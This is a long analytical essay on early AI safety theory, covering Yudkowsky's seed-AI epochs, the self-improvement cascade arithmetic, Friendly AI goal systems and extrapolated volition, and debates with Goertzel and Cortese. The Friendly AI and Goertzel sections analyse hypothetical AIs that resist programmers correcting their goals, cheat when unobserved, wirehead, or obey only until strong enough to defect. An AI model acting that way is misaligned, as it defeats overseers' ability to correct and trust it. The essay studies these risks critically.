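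When the AI improves the retrieval routine, it becomes a partial cause of its own design, which Yudkowsky called "self-encapsulation". If the programmers later make the AI more intelligent by changing something else, it can return to the routine and find improvements it missed before. One improvement by the programmers has then led to a second by the AI, though a third is not guaranteed. If the AI has redesigned only a few small components, these secondary effects will be minor compared with what the programmers do.

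He used the same idea to separate two kinds of self-improvement. In the weak kind, a process that doesn't change acts on a growing stock of material. Human culture is an example, since knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but human brains have stayed roughly the same for fifty thousand years. In the strong kind, which a seed AI is meant to achieve, the gains also improve the process that produces them. Yudkowsky warned that the growth of human culture can't be used to predict how fast strong self-improvement would go at first, because the intelligence doing the improving would start out very weak. He wrote that a project could not count on "exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core".

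He also expected the AI to become a good programmer early. People have no sense organ for code, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter, who has to place each dot by reasoning. If its developers gave the AI a sensory modality for code, it could perceive the structure of a program as directly as we see a chair. It might then beat people at programming while still being worse than them at most other things.

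As long as the AI can improve only what the programmers measure, they have some control over the partnership because they decide what counts as better. Their control depends on the quality of their tests, since a routine that responds faster but returns slightly worse concepts will pass a speed test. Once the AI can judge how a change affects its intelligence as a whole, it no longer needs the programmers' measures, and the chapter gives no way to check its judgement.

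### The epochs, and where the list stops

Yudkowsky drew up four sets of developmental epochs to track this shift from programmers to machine. The first covers "holonic" understanding, his term for seeing a thing both as a whole made of parts and as a part of something larger. The second covers self-improvement, the third covers the balance between people and machine, and the fourth covers overall intelligence. An AI may be in the third epoch of one set and the second epoch of another.

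| Epoch | Understanding of code | Self-improvement | People and machine | Overall intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Rewrites code without changing the algorithm, as an optimising compiler does | Applies fixed routines until no opportunities remain | The AI adds no more than an ordinary compiler | Tool-level: does what programmers specify, or learns in a single domain |
| Second | Recognises that different algorithms can serve the same simple purpose | Searches for improvements, but needs exponentially more computing for linear gains | The AI improves a few components without noticeably speeding up the project | Prehuman: has some mind-like behaviour, but not a significant subset of human intelligence |
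| Third | Connects simple measures of usefulness to particular algorithms, and can invent and test new ones | Always has many possible improvements in view, though perhaps minor ones; only programmers open up new kinds | The AI may do a significant share of the work, but the programmers' creativity drives progress | Infrahuman: has the same basic character as human intelligence, but is substantially inferior |
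| Fourth | Understands how code produces intelligence, and can add a new process that contributes to it | Sometimes becomes intelligent enough to see new kinds of improvement | Both make the same kind of improvements, but the programmers are better at it or have more time | No fourth epoch |
| Missing from the list | None named | Progress continues without programmers | The AI equals the programmers, then overtakes them | Human-equivalent, then transhuman |

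Yudkowsky himself called the list visibly incomplete. He said the next epochs were obvious and described them in a paragraph of prose, but he left them off the list because he considered the subject taboo. AI researchers had claimed human equivalence in the past and fallen short, and were now very reluctant to discuss it, let alone anything beyond it. Yudkowsky also wanted readers to be able to accept his distinctions between epochs without having to believe that any machine would reach them.

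These are reasons of tact, and he gave no technical reason for stopping where he did. But the missing epochs differ in kind from the ones in the list. An engineer could design a test for the third epoch of understanding, for instance by giving the AI a slow algorithm and a measure of speed and asking for a faster one. "The AI overtakes the programmers" describes a result but not how the AI would achieve it. Without the taboo, Yudkowsky could have added a few rows to the table, but they would probably have been no more informative than the paragraph he wrote.

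In the epochs for overall intelligence, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI counts as infrahuman if people who talk to it recognise a mind on the other end. Many chatbot users would say they recognise one, but the same systems are better than most people at some difficult tasks, so the test no longer shows that a machine is below the human level. The scale for people and machine has lasted better because it depends on who makes the improvements and doesn't require ranking whole minds.

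### When one improvement leads to another

Whether progress can continue without programmers depends on how many further improvements each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky compared this to a row of dominoes. He wrote that we have some feeling for what happens when one domino falls, but the result depends on how the others are arranged. It might fall alone, knock over a handful of others, or bring down the whole row.

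He made this comparison in words, and the arithmetic is the same as for the nuclear chain reaction he used in 2013. Suppose that each improvement triggers k more on average, all about equally valuable. The programmers make one improvement, the AI responds with k, those lead to k², and so on. For k below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

At k = 0.5, one improvement by the programmers becomes two in total. At k = 0.9 it becomes ten, and at k = 0.99 a hundred. At k = 1, each improvement leads to another, so the total has no limit.

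The AI's share of the improvements in such a cascade equals k. At k = 0.9, the AI makes nine improvements in ten and the programmers make one. Progress would still eventually stop without the programmers, because every cascade below k = 1 dies out and somebody has to start the next one. In this simplified model, the AI equals its programmers at k = 0.5, well before it can do without them.

The threshold is also hard to detect early. The programmers' improvement and the first nine rounds that follow add up to about 6.5 at k = 0.9, 10 at k = 1 and 16 at k = 1.1, and a team with rough measurements might not notice the difference. After 49 rounds, the totals are about 9.9, 50 and 1,164. The difference would then be obvious, but the team at k = 1.1 would have found out too late to change the design of the early machine.

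In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky had sketched what determines k, using three quantities: power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the AI's raw computing capacity, and efficiency is how much intelligence its software gets out of that capacity. Intelligence depends on both. A more intelligent AI can optimise its own code better, which raises its efficiency and, in turn, its intelligence. So k is the rise in efficiency per unit of intelligence multiplied by the rise in intelligence per unit of efficiency. If each extra unit of intelligence makes the code 2 percent more efficient, and each percent of efficiency adds 0.3 units of intelligence, then k is 0.6.

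He wrote that an AI has "bottlenecked" when the first slope is close to zero. But any k that stays below 1 also halts the process, possibly at a much higher level. He called the point where the gains sustain themselves the Transcend Point, and placed a Singularity Point beyond it. There the AI also increases its own power, for example by designing better chips, and so removes the limit set by fixed hardware.

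A fixed k is too simple, because k falls if the AI uses up the easy improvements first and rises if a more intelligent AI sees possibilities that it could not see before. In the 2002 chapter, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a ladder and asked whether an AI on each rung could see enough improvements to reach the next. He admitted that "we have no idea" where open-ended self-improvement begins, or how fast it would go. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, later surveyed the limits that computation places on the process. Such limits imply that k must eventually fall below 1, but they would help a designer only if they showed that this happens near the human level rather than far above it.

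### Max More's bottleneck

More's objection amounts to saying k may fall below 1 at about the human level. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky replied first that the main bottleneck would come earlier. An AI can only make its existing parts faster until it understands its own architecture and can design new abilities. His precedent was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb, including the rules for modifying rules. It had produced striking results in game-playing and circuit design, but it got stuck because it could not program itself for new domains. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to stall at the same point, below the human level, and then to pass the human level quickly once it got past that point. He said he attached "no great force" to the claim that this would be the last bottleneck.

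His second reply was that an AI with every human ability would also have a computer's speed and precision, and the combination would put it "considerably on the other side of transhuman". He imagined Kasparov combined with Deep Blue, a player who could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, pause for a fraction of a second while automatically searching a million moves, and carry on thinking with the answer.

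Yudkowsky then made a stronger case for More's position than More had. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which could be a coincidence but might also mark a bottleneck that stops every mind. Someone who had to guess where AIs would stop could therefore reasonably guess "the same place as all the other sentients". He answered that people do not rewire their own brains. A genetic program does the wiring, and it is not intelligent in the way a person is. The human level therefore shows where that program reached its limit, and is not evidence about a mind that can redesign itself.

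This is a fair answer to the argument from human sameness, but it gives no positive reason to expect the climb to continue. We have never observed a mind that redesigns itself, so we have no evidence about whether such a mind would get stuck at our level or pass it. Yudkowsky seems to have seen this, since he wrote twice in his reply that More could be right. If a seed AI reached human-equivalent ability on limited hardware, and its programmers had already made its software as efficient as the AI could, he wrote, it might stay at that level through two or three doublings of computing power. He thought this could last ten years at most.

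At 18 months per doubling, the rate Yudkowsky used elsewhere, two or three doublings take three to four and a half years, which would be a long time for a design team. Within ten years, engineers could test a human-equivalent machine thoroughly, confirm its goals while they still understood its reasoning, and plan the next machine with its help. The 1998 analysis therefore allowed for the slow transition designers would want, although its author did not expect it.

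### Human equivalence as a chimera

By 2002 Yudkowsky's view had become firmer, and in the chapter he called human-equivalent AI a "chimera", meaning both a mythical creature and an awkward hybrid. He thought infrahuman and transhuman AI were plausible as lasting states, but human-equivalent AI was not.

His main argument was that if intelligence has limits, it would be an astonishing coincidence for them to lie exactly at the human level. We find intelligence at that level because humans were the first species to become intelligent enough to study the question. Our ancestors were still evolving when they reached that level, and nothing suggests that evolution had reached a limit. It would be a further coincidence if evolution working on neurons and programmers working on transistors faced the same limits. An AI would stay at the human level for long only if every route to further improvement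 were blocked there.

The second argument was that there is no reason for machines' abilities to develop in human proportions, because their hardware and architecture differ from ours. Yudkowsky expected an uneven "ability surface" with hills and spikes. He listed advantages that might produce it, including a sense for code, very fast sequences of simple steps, freedom from boredom, and the option of adding hardware. The brain's prefrontal area grew about sixfold, relative to other primates, in five million years. Computing power, doubling every 18 months, would grow sixfold in 3.9 years.

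These arguments support different conclusions. If the second is right, no machine will match people in every ability at once, because some of its abilities will be ahead and others behind. The first implies that the machine won't stop at our level, but not that it will pass through quickly. The human range is wide. Chess programs were beating amateurs in the late 1960s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, even though nothing about chess stops programs at the human level. Yudkowsky needed the cascade to get from "no reason to stop" to "no extended period", and he had just said that nobody knew where the cascade begins.

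### The uneven systems of 2026

On balance, the AI systems of 2026 are evidence for his view. In this year's paper on the economic alignment problem, the scores across ten domains are uneven, with some much higher than others. Such unevenness is why LessWrong's *Relative ability* advises against the term "human-equivalent", which suggests that an AI is about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic.

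He was less accurate about which abilities would be strong and which would be weak. Two of the weak points in those scores, speed and memory, are close to the advantages he expected machines to have over people. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Kinds of Minds*, which uses Hall's term "diahuman" for an AI that is crossing the human range, made a similar assumption. It listed chess as already beyond the human scale and contrasted it with reading and writing, which are now among the models' strengths. Newer models may have a different profile. Yudkowsky had at least warned that the advantages of ordinary computer programs "will not necessarily carry over to real AI", because a mind is as different from the program that runs it as a person is from a cell.

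Yudkowsky's 16 steps did not carry over well to today's AI systems, because developers train these systems instead of designing them by hand. No programmer writes a symbol for three. Developers choose a network, a training procedure and a large body of data, much of it human writing, and the network acquires some working notion of three during training, along with many other things that nobody listed as milestones. The steps were based on the assumption that people would have to understand each part of a mind before they could build it. Developers got a good deal of general ability without that understanding, so they skipped the tests that came with it.

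Training also weakens the argument from coincidence. Yudkowsky was right that nothing in the laws of nature favours the human level, but a system that learns by imitating people could stay in the human range for some time because its examples go no further than the best human work. This could happen even if there is no general limit on intelligence. Developers can get around it, for example by rewarding a model for correct answers that no person supplied, but such methods work best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. In subjects where only people can judge, the human level may be a real slow zone.

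Co-design has changed for the same reason. Yudkowsky pictured an AI that reads its own source code, understands what each part contributes to its thinking, and rewrites it. A trained network's abilities lie in billions of numerical weights that neither it nor its developers can read in this way. It can improve things around the weights, such as the training code, data and experiments, but it is then helping to build a successor instead of rewriting itself. AI systems already do part of this work, often judged by performance measures that their developers supply, which is how Yudkowsky said a weak AI would have to begin.

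His claim that the human-equivalent stage would be short has not yet had a clean test. A machine that is superhuman at mathematics but poor at remembering what happened last week does not pass through human equivalence at any identifiable date. For the same reason, a project that aims to build human-equivalent AI has to specify which abilities it means and how good each should be.

The order in which those abilities arrive matters more than their average. Yudkowsky, crediting the AI developer Peter Voss, noted that a spike in learning or self-improvement tends to raise a machine's other abilities, and he compared such abilities to the central squares of a chessboard. If he was right, a machine with many weak points could still be close to open-ended improvement, as long as AI research was not one of them. Designers who wait for the weak points to disappear before preparing for a transhuman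 machine would then be tracking the wrong abilities.

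## Fixing the goal first or building first: Yudkowsky and Goertzel

Yudkowsky thought designers preparing for a transhuman machine should first work out how it will form and correct its goals, and finish this work before any machine can rewrite itself. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has led several attempts to build a general intelligence, thought they should first build simple general systems, study them, and develop the theory from the results. Neither expected people to specify the mechanism of a profoundly transhuman machine.

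Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed as colleagues. Goertzel wrote a blurb for Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, calling it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. In 2008 the Singularity Institute and Goertzel's company Novamente jointly funded the start of OpenCog, his open-source project to build a general AI. *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) recounts that Goertzel also held the title of director of research at the institute for a time, although OpenCog was the only research he directed there.

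### A goal the machine can be wrong about

Yudkowsky began *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) by ruling out designs whose safety depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such designs might work well for a while and then fail completely as the AI improves. He also assumed that people would be unable to restrain the AI by force. Safety therefore has to come from what the AI wants. He called the outcome it wants for its own sake the supergoal, and anything it wants as a means to that outcome a subgoal.

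Any reasonably intelligent system can correct its subgoals, since it drops a plan when it learns that the plan won't work. A seed AI can also correct its own code. But an AI with a fixed supergoal has no reason to correct that supergoal, and it has a reason to stop anyone else from doing so. Yudkowsky showed this with an example. Suppose an AI has three supergoals and its programmers want to delete the third. If it lets them, its future self will work for only two of its present goals, so only those two will be fulfilled. If it stops them, all three will be. The AI judges both futures by its present goals, so it stops the programmers.

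This count is the best argument for Yudkowsky's plan to fix the goal first. A team that builds first and adds a correctable goal later will be adding it to a machine that has a reason to refuse. Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions, such as an AI that accepts the change because its programmers will otherwise destroy it, but he added that this AI would do better to cheat if it could get away with it.

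In Yudkowsky's own design, the AI tries to achieve something outside the program, which he called Friendliness. It treats the supergoal the programmers have written as a hypothesis, its current best description of Friendliness. He named this arrangement "external reference semantics" and explained it with beliefs about the sky. An AI that can edit its own concepts can change the colour in its concept of the sky from blue to green, but this doesn't change the colour of the real sky.

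The distinction matters because an AI could understand its task in other ways. If it tries to satisfy whatever its concept of Friendliness contains, it can replace the contents with something easy and count that as success. Yudkowsky called this a "wireheading" failure, after the idea of wiring an electrode into the brain's pleasure centre. If it tries to satisfy the list its programmers wrote, it won't do this, but it will resist them when they try to correct a mistake in the list. An AI that tries to achieve what the list approximates has no reason to do either.

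Such an AI treats what its programmers say as evidence. Suppose it is considering an action that it thinks is 90 percent likely to be Friendly. It believes that programmers nearly always object to unfriendly actions, often approve of friendly ones, sometimes say nothing, and rarely get it wrong. Yudkowsky put numbers on these beliefs by imagining 100,000 possible worlds:

| What the programmer says | Worlds where the action is Friendly | Worlds where it is not | Resulting chance that it is Friendly |
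|---|---|---|---|
| "It is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "It is unfriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

A single objection from a programmer lowers the AI's confidence in an action from 90 percent to almost zero. If the programmers say nothing, its confidence rises slightly, because they are more likely to speak up about something bad.

The AI also has a reason to let its programmers object. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, it cannot tell whether Friendliness means X or Y. It has a 90 percent chance of choosing correctly if it asks the programmers and a 50 percent chance if it doesn't, so preventing them from answering would make it much more likely to choose wrongly.

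That reason weakens as the AI becomes more certain. If the programmers are as reliable as in the table but the AI starts out 99.99 percent sure that the action is Friendly, their objection leaves it about 53 percent sure, and it might go ahead. That is the right result if its confidence is justified. But if the confidence comes from an error in its reasoning, the programmers' objection may not stop it when they most need it to.

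The numbers also depend on the AI's belief that its programmers know what Friendliness is, and a young AI believes this only because they typed it in. Yudkowsky admitted that this is circular. Untrustworthy programmers would type in the same thing, so the programmers' assurances cannot remove a doubt that the AI gets from another source. If it reads about human nature on the internet and decides there is at least a 0.2 percent chance that they overrate their own reliability, it will never give their statements more than 99.8 percent confidence. Honest mistakes would reduce its trust in them only slightly, but a deliberate lie could make it doubt everything they had told it, including the methods they gave it for detecting lies.

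### One mistake under four designs

Yudkowsky illustrated the design with a programmer who tells an AI, "Love thy mommy and daddy." The AI takes this to mean that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The programmer says this isn't what he meant and asks the AI to revise its goal.

An AI with a fixed goal refuses the revision because it would make a universe full of copies less likely. What he meant by "love" doesn't affect that.

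In the second version, the programmers have added a patch that makes the AI care about their corrections. The AI concludes that its real supergoal must be a programmer's satisfaction with its goal system, and that the best way to satisfy him is to rewire his brain. When he protests, the AI answers that he will soon be satisfied with this too.

In the third, the AI treats his words as evidence of what a sane version of him would want. It agrees to revise its goal because his latest statement probably reflects more knowledge than his first, but it has already transformed the Midwest while they were talking.

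In the fourth version, the AI applies external reference semantics more thoroughly. It also has some ethical injunctions and rehearsals called "wisdom tournaments", in which it considers how it would have handled a problem when its design was worse. It still makes the same wrong guess about what the programmer wants. But it knows that it has been wrong about goals before, and that a ten-second delay does far less harm than destroying the Midwest by mistake, so it asks him before acting, and he tells it not to proceed.

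All four machines misunderstand the instruction, but only the last does so harmlessly. The last machine illustrates what Yudkowsky meant by a structure that overcomes programmers' errors. He hoped such a structure would eventually overcome errors in their philosophy too, so that every team that got the structure right would end up with the same Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky invented the example, however, including the AI's behavior. The last machine asks because it already understands that its programmer would mind losing the Midwest. Otherwise, it would have no reason to take more care over this decision than any other. He accepted that the AI needs some correct content before the structure can find the rest, but his example doesn't establish how much.

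### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) turned from how an AI holds its goal to what that goal should be. He proposed that the AI start by working out what humanity would want under better conditions, and then act where those wishes agree.

Yudkowsky explained "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Fred has decided to take box A, but his volition is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Extrapolating a volition means predicting such a choice.

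The AI has to predict what people would want if they not only knew more but also thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. Yudkowsky concluded that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. Finally, the AI has to assume that people had "grown up farther together", so it must predict how they would influence one another and may not treat each person as if he had made up his mind alone.

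Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far to trust such a prediction. "Spread" is how unpredictable a volition is, and "muddle" is how inconsistent it is. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person. At a short distance, he would readily agree with it. At a medium distance, he would find it obvious, but only after a long education. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. The difference between medium and long distance resembles the difference between slightly and profoundly transhuman AI, because in both cases people go from following the reasoning with effort to not following it at all.

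A set of volitions is "coherent" if many people strongly agree, their wishes are neither muddled nor spread out, and nobody strongly disagrees. This differs from a majority vote because a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent. The AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

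He left almost everything else to the machine. He called the process that turns knowledge of Fred's brain into Fred's volition "something complicated". He thought that nobody could write it as an ordinary program, and that programmers would have to teach it to a machine that was already generally intelligent. He called the scheme an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure whose first task is to find out what people would want in its place. The replacement could be a better way to extrapolate volitions, a constitution, or no AI at all.

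The programmers would decide whose wishes count at the start (those of everyone alive), how the first extrapolation works, and what happens when it fails. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to predict, a young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. Yudkowsky chose a collective procedure because people could later replace it with one that grants each person's wishes separately. He thought the reverse change would be impossible, since no individual's wish could rewrite the rules for everyone.

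Yudkowsky had a similar reason for leaving out a list of moral principles. He imagined human psychology as hundreds of drives, of which a programmer copies ten. Even if the copies were good, the AI would act "in total disregard" of the rest, and might protect people from harm by taking away their freedom. With an extrapolated volition, the AI can look for drives that the programmers forgot.

Yudkowsky therefore specified a procedure for finding the goal but said almost nothing about the mechanism. As a test, he considered having an unusually tolerant "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But a good future may horrify the person who sees it, just as parts of America in 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800, including abolitionists. The judge would block moral progress by rejecting everything shocking, but would be useless if they tolerated anything.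 Yudkowsky thought a more complete theory would settle whether the project needs such a judge.

The proposal also complicates his order of work. Designers can fix the procedure in advance, but the full content of the goal exists only after a machine has predicted how billions of people would mature together. They therefore have to build a machine that is at least slightly transhuman before they can learn the whole goal.

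### What Yudkowsky withdrew

Yudkowsky revised part of his 2004 proposal after two days, and the published essay calls that part "already obsolete". He had confused a starting procedure with a description of a pleasant place to live. His rules about coherence and influence would force people to compromise. In a starting procedure, people would have to compromise even on how to stop compromising, which would make the programmers' first attempt hard to replace. He decided that the rules might suit a finished society but should appear in the starting procedure only if they didn't obstruct changes to it. He added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

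Yudkowsky later wrote that his 2001 theory was "not even close" to right, though he could see the foundations of the new model in it. He also disowned a belief he had formed at sixteen, that a powerful enough self-improving machine would become Friendly without further help. He said he didn't admit there was a problem until he was twenty.

Yudkowsky deserves credit for publishing these corrections, but each came from more thinking rather than from a result. People who build systems discover some of their mistakes when a system does something they didn't expect. Yudkowsky had no comparable way to find out whether his 2004 theory was better than his 2001 theory.

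### Goertzel's case for experiment

Three months before that essay, Goertzel (2004) argued in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* that experiments would have to answer the central question of which goals an AI will keep as it repeatedly rewrites itself. He wrote that the properties of goal systems under repeated self-modification were "basically unknown" and that people could explore them seriously only once they had reasonably intelligent, self-modifying systems.

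Goertzel hypothesised that abstract principles survive better than specific rules. He doubted that "Don't kill humans" would last, and he considered "humaneness", Yudkowsky's earlier name for what people wish they were, too messy to survive. He proposed "Voluntary Joyous Growth" instead, under which the AI would maximise happiness, growth and choice, with growth meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He expected such principles to act as attractors, a mathematical term for states that a system tends to settle into from many different starting points.

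Goertzel wanted to build these values into the whole system. His Novamente design, for example, could reward the process that forms new concepts when a concept contains a lot of new pattern or makes the system happier. The AI would then pursue growth and joy in the way it thinks as well as in its top-level goals.

Survival is a strange way to choose a goal, however, since bad goals may survive too. Goertzel's example was a lust for power, which he thought would probably persist through repeated self-modification because it is simple and abstract. His preferred principle also gives people little protection. When two beings want incompatible things, the choice that leads to more happiness and growth overall takes priority, and that could easily be the machine's. He doubted anyone could guarantee that people who want to go on living as they do now could do so.

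Goertzel's objections to humaneness were better. The result depends on how people's wishes are combined, and someone has to choose the method. Most people might also wish for something he thought harmful, such as belief in God, just as most people once accepted slavery. Designers could ask what wiser people would want, but then they would need a standard of wisdom. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay on volition can be read as a reply to that last point, because in it he tries to take the standard from each person's own wish to know more and be better. The programmers still have to choose how to extrapolate from that wish, as he acknowledged.

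Goertzel ended by proposing that researchers study AI below the human level as quickly and carefully as possible, publish their findings, and help the public understand the choice. The plan then split into two options, both ending with "hope for the best". If self-modifying AI looked too dangerous, researchers would build a stable AI, only somewhat smarter than people, to prevent anyone from creating a more advanced one. If the danger looked acceptable compared with others, they would build general AI as fast as they could and teach it their values.

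### The "Scary Idea"

By 2010, some of the institute's followers were telling Goertzel that he would kill everyone if OpenCog succeeded. His post gave this view a name. The Scary Idea is that anyone who makes progress toward advanced AI without a design that is provably safe is highly likely to end the human race. Since he couldn't find a clear argument for it, he put one together from things he had heard:

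1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values is likely to drift away from them.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff is highly likely to end badly unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.

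Goertzel found the first premise plausible. He rejected the second because human values have changed many times and seemed to him fairly robust. On the third, he thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before a system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very intelligent human. He expected gradual progress to that level. On the fourth, he had no strong opinion about the odds. He said they would depend on features of the AI that only experiments could identify.

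The third premise matters most for the order of work. Yudkowsky wanted the goal system ready early because a seed AI might take off while still well below human level. Goertzel expected no takeoff until much later, so he could study simple systems without that fear. If takeoff can begin at a lower level than he expected, his experiments could start one.

Goertzel returned to the argument in an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel recalled that a guest lecturer from the institute had told his class at Rutgers University in 2010 that a superhuman AI built without a theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she cited the odds that a random mind would do so. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AI friendly-looking goals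 and a roughly human-like architecture, and bring it up with care.

This answers the first premise well but the second poorly. A programmer who copies ten human drives and misses the rest is trying to make a friendly mind, not choosing one at random, and he may still fail badly. Goertzel's claim that human values are robust doesn't quite address this case either, because those values have changed in people whose psychology otherwise stayed the same.

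Muehlhauser conceded that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea that satisfied him, though it was a common view at the institute. He said he planned to write up whatever he still believed after trying to formalise it.

They also disagreed about a machine whose goal is to reshape every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought such a machine would be unlikely to change its goal, however intelligent it became. Goertzel suspected that no such machine is possible. He argued that pursuing an explicit goal takes a lot of computing, so a real system would do much of its thinking in other ways and might drift away from a stupid goal as it interacted with the world. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this and said the other side had none either. But systems that drift away from stupid goals may also drift away from good ones, including those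 their teachers worked hard to instil.

In a review of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) added that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often treat arguments that a terrible outcome is possible as if they showed that it is likely. He also thought that they attributed to AI in general a danger specific to machines that maximise a reward. He preferred David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's account of intelligence as open-ended development in close contact with a changing environment. The first criticism is fair, though designers have to plan for severe possibilities as well as likely outcomes. The second gives designers a reason to avoid reward maximisers, but it doesn't show what an open-ended system will develop into.

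### Whether the lessons carry over

In 2010 Goertzel proposed starting with artificial toddlers, video game characters, robot butlers and helpers for scientists. Researchers would study how these systems think and how ethically they behave, and build a theory from the evidence. By 2012, OpenCog was about half finished. He expected the completed program to resemble a gifted but very uneven child, and thought people would have to teach it about the world much as parents do.

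Yudkowsky's rule against relying on limited intelligence is also an objection to this kind of evidence. A toddler AI may obey because it shares its teachers' values, or because it has noticed that it can't get away with disobeying. It would behave the same way in either case until it became powerful enough to get away with it, so the experiments would provide the least evidence about its behaviour after that point, when it matters most. Goertzel largely accepted this in 2004, when he wrote that even such experiments "will be of limited value", because the change they prepare for makes all earlier understanding obsolete.

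The timing adds to the difficulty. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted a 16-year gap between human-level AI and the Singularity. In his 2015 review, Goertzel expected the gap to be much shorter. If Goertzel is right, researchers will have little time to study stronger machines, and most of their evidence will come from machines well below the human level.

Goertzel's plan also needs people to stop at the right moment. He wrote that once the theory was ready, humanity would decide together whether to go ahead, pause, or build an AI to watch over everyone. Yet he insisted in the same post that humanity is not going to halt technological progress voluntarily, and he recognised that someone might hastily turn an early system into a superhuman one. The list of ways to wipe out humanity in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay starts with people who find a few designs that work, don't necessarily understand why,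 and combine them into a machine that improves itself. Goertzel didn't propose this, but his early systems would make it easier.

Experiments on weak systems are still worth doing because they can expose a bad design, even if they can't show that a design is safe. If a goal disappears after three rounds of self-modification in a simple program, designers have good reason not to trust it in a powerful one. Yudkowsky needed such evidence too, since he wrote that he would trust no design until he saw it work, and he expected programmers to tinker with the starting procedure for years. Laboratories that now use AI models to help with alignment research also depend on lessons from weaker systems carrying over to stronger ones.

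Goertzel replied that theory developed without building systems may describe nothing that anyone builds. By 2015 Yudkowsky's institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, employed young mathematicians to prove theorems related to Friendly AI, and Goertzel said that none of the theorems yet had any particular practical implications. In a 2010 post, he had given two reasons to expect this. A proof that a machine will achieve goal G is useful only if someone can write safety down as G, and any proof about a physical machine relies on a theory of physics that scientists may later revise.

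The AI systems that laboratories later built partly support Goertzel's view. Yudkowsky's 2001 design needs a place in the program that holds the supergoal and the evidence for and against it. Developers of a trained network cannot point to such a place. They still want the machine to accept correction and check before doing anything drastic, as it does in Yudkowsky's story, but they have to train it to behave that way and then test whether it does. This is closer to Goertzel's order of work, although they didn't build his architecture either.

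### GOLEM and the objection from unpredictability

Goertzel had sketched a theoretical design of his own, GOLEM, by 2010 and described it in a paper in 2014. GOLEM is a superintelligent AI that can modify itself extensively and might still keep its original goal. He considered it closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had made public. But it would use far too much computing power, and he told Muehlhauser in 2012 that he didn't know whether anyone could ever build it.

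He suspected the problem was general, and that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power must have some "fundamental unpredictability", so designers can have a proof or a practical machine but not both. He based this on neuroscience and his experience of designing AI systems, and offered no derivation. One wasteful design shows that a correct proof can be no help to an engineer, but it doesn't show that every safe design is wasteful.

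Cortese (2014) took the objection further in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that unpredictability is part of what superintelligence is, and that designers cannot remove one without removing the other. In his view, people want such a machine because it will have thoughts they cannot have, so they contradict themselves if they also want to know in advance what it will come up with.

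Yudkowsky was trying to fix the machine's aim, so this is a less serious problem for him than for someone trying to predict its ideas. We can know that Kasparov is trying to win at chess without knowing what moves he will make. Similarly, if we ask a superintelligence to cure a disease, we can expect a cure without knowing what it will be. Goertzel's version is harder to answer because he doubted that the aim would stay fixed.

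Cortese also objected that it was morally wrong to let any one agent decide the fate of humanity, and equally wrong to give a self-modifying mind permanent values it didn't choose. Yudkowsky had partly answered the first objection, since his machine is supposed to replace itself or shut down if people would want that. The second is difficult to act on because designers have to give the machine some values to start with, and it will use them to judge any others it considers.

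In Cortese's alternative, the AI improves itself in steps. After each step, it must raise human intelligence to match its own, with brain implants for instance, and confirm the result with a test before continuing. No machine would then become profoundly transhuman, because people would keep up and could always check its reasoning. The scheme still needs a goal that survives repeated self-modification, although Cortese claimed it avoids this, because the AI must keep treating human improvement as a necessary step however many times it rewrites itself. If it dropped that step, it would leave people behind.

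Yudkowsky's volition, Goertzel's joyous growth and Cortese's equal steps all fail if the machine does not keep its goal while it changes. In 2004 Yudkowsky called this problem "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky became increasingly impressed by its difficulty over the following decade, and his followers no longer expected him to solve it alone.

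## Mathematical specifications: AIXI, the Gödel machine and tiling agents

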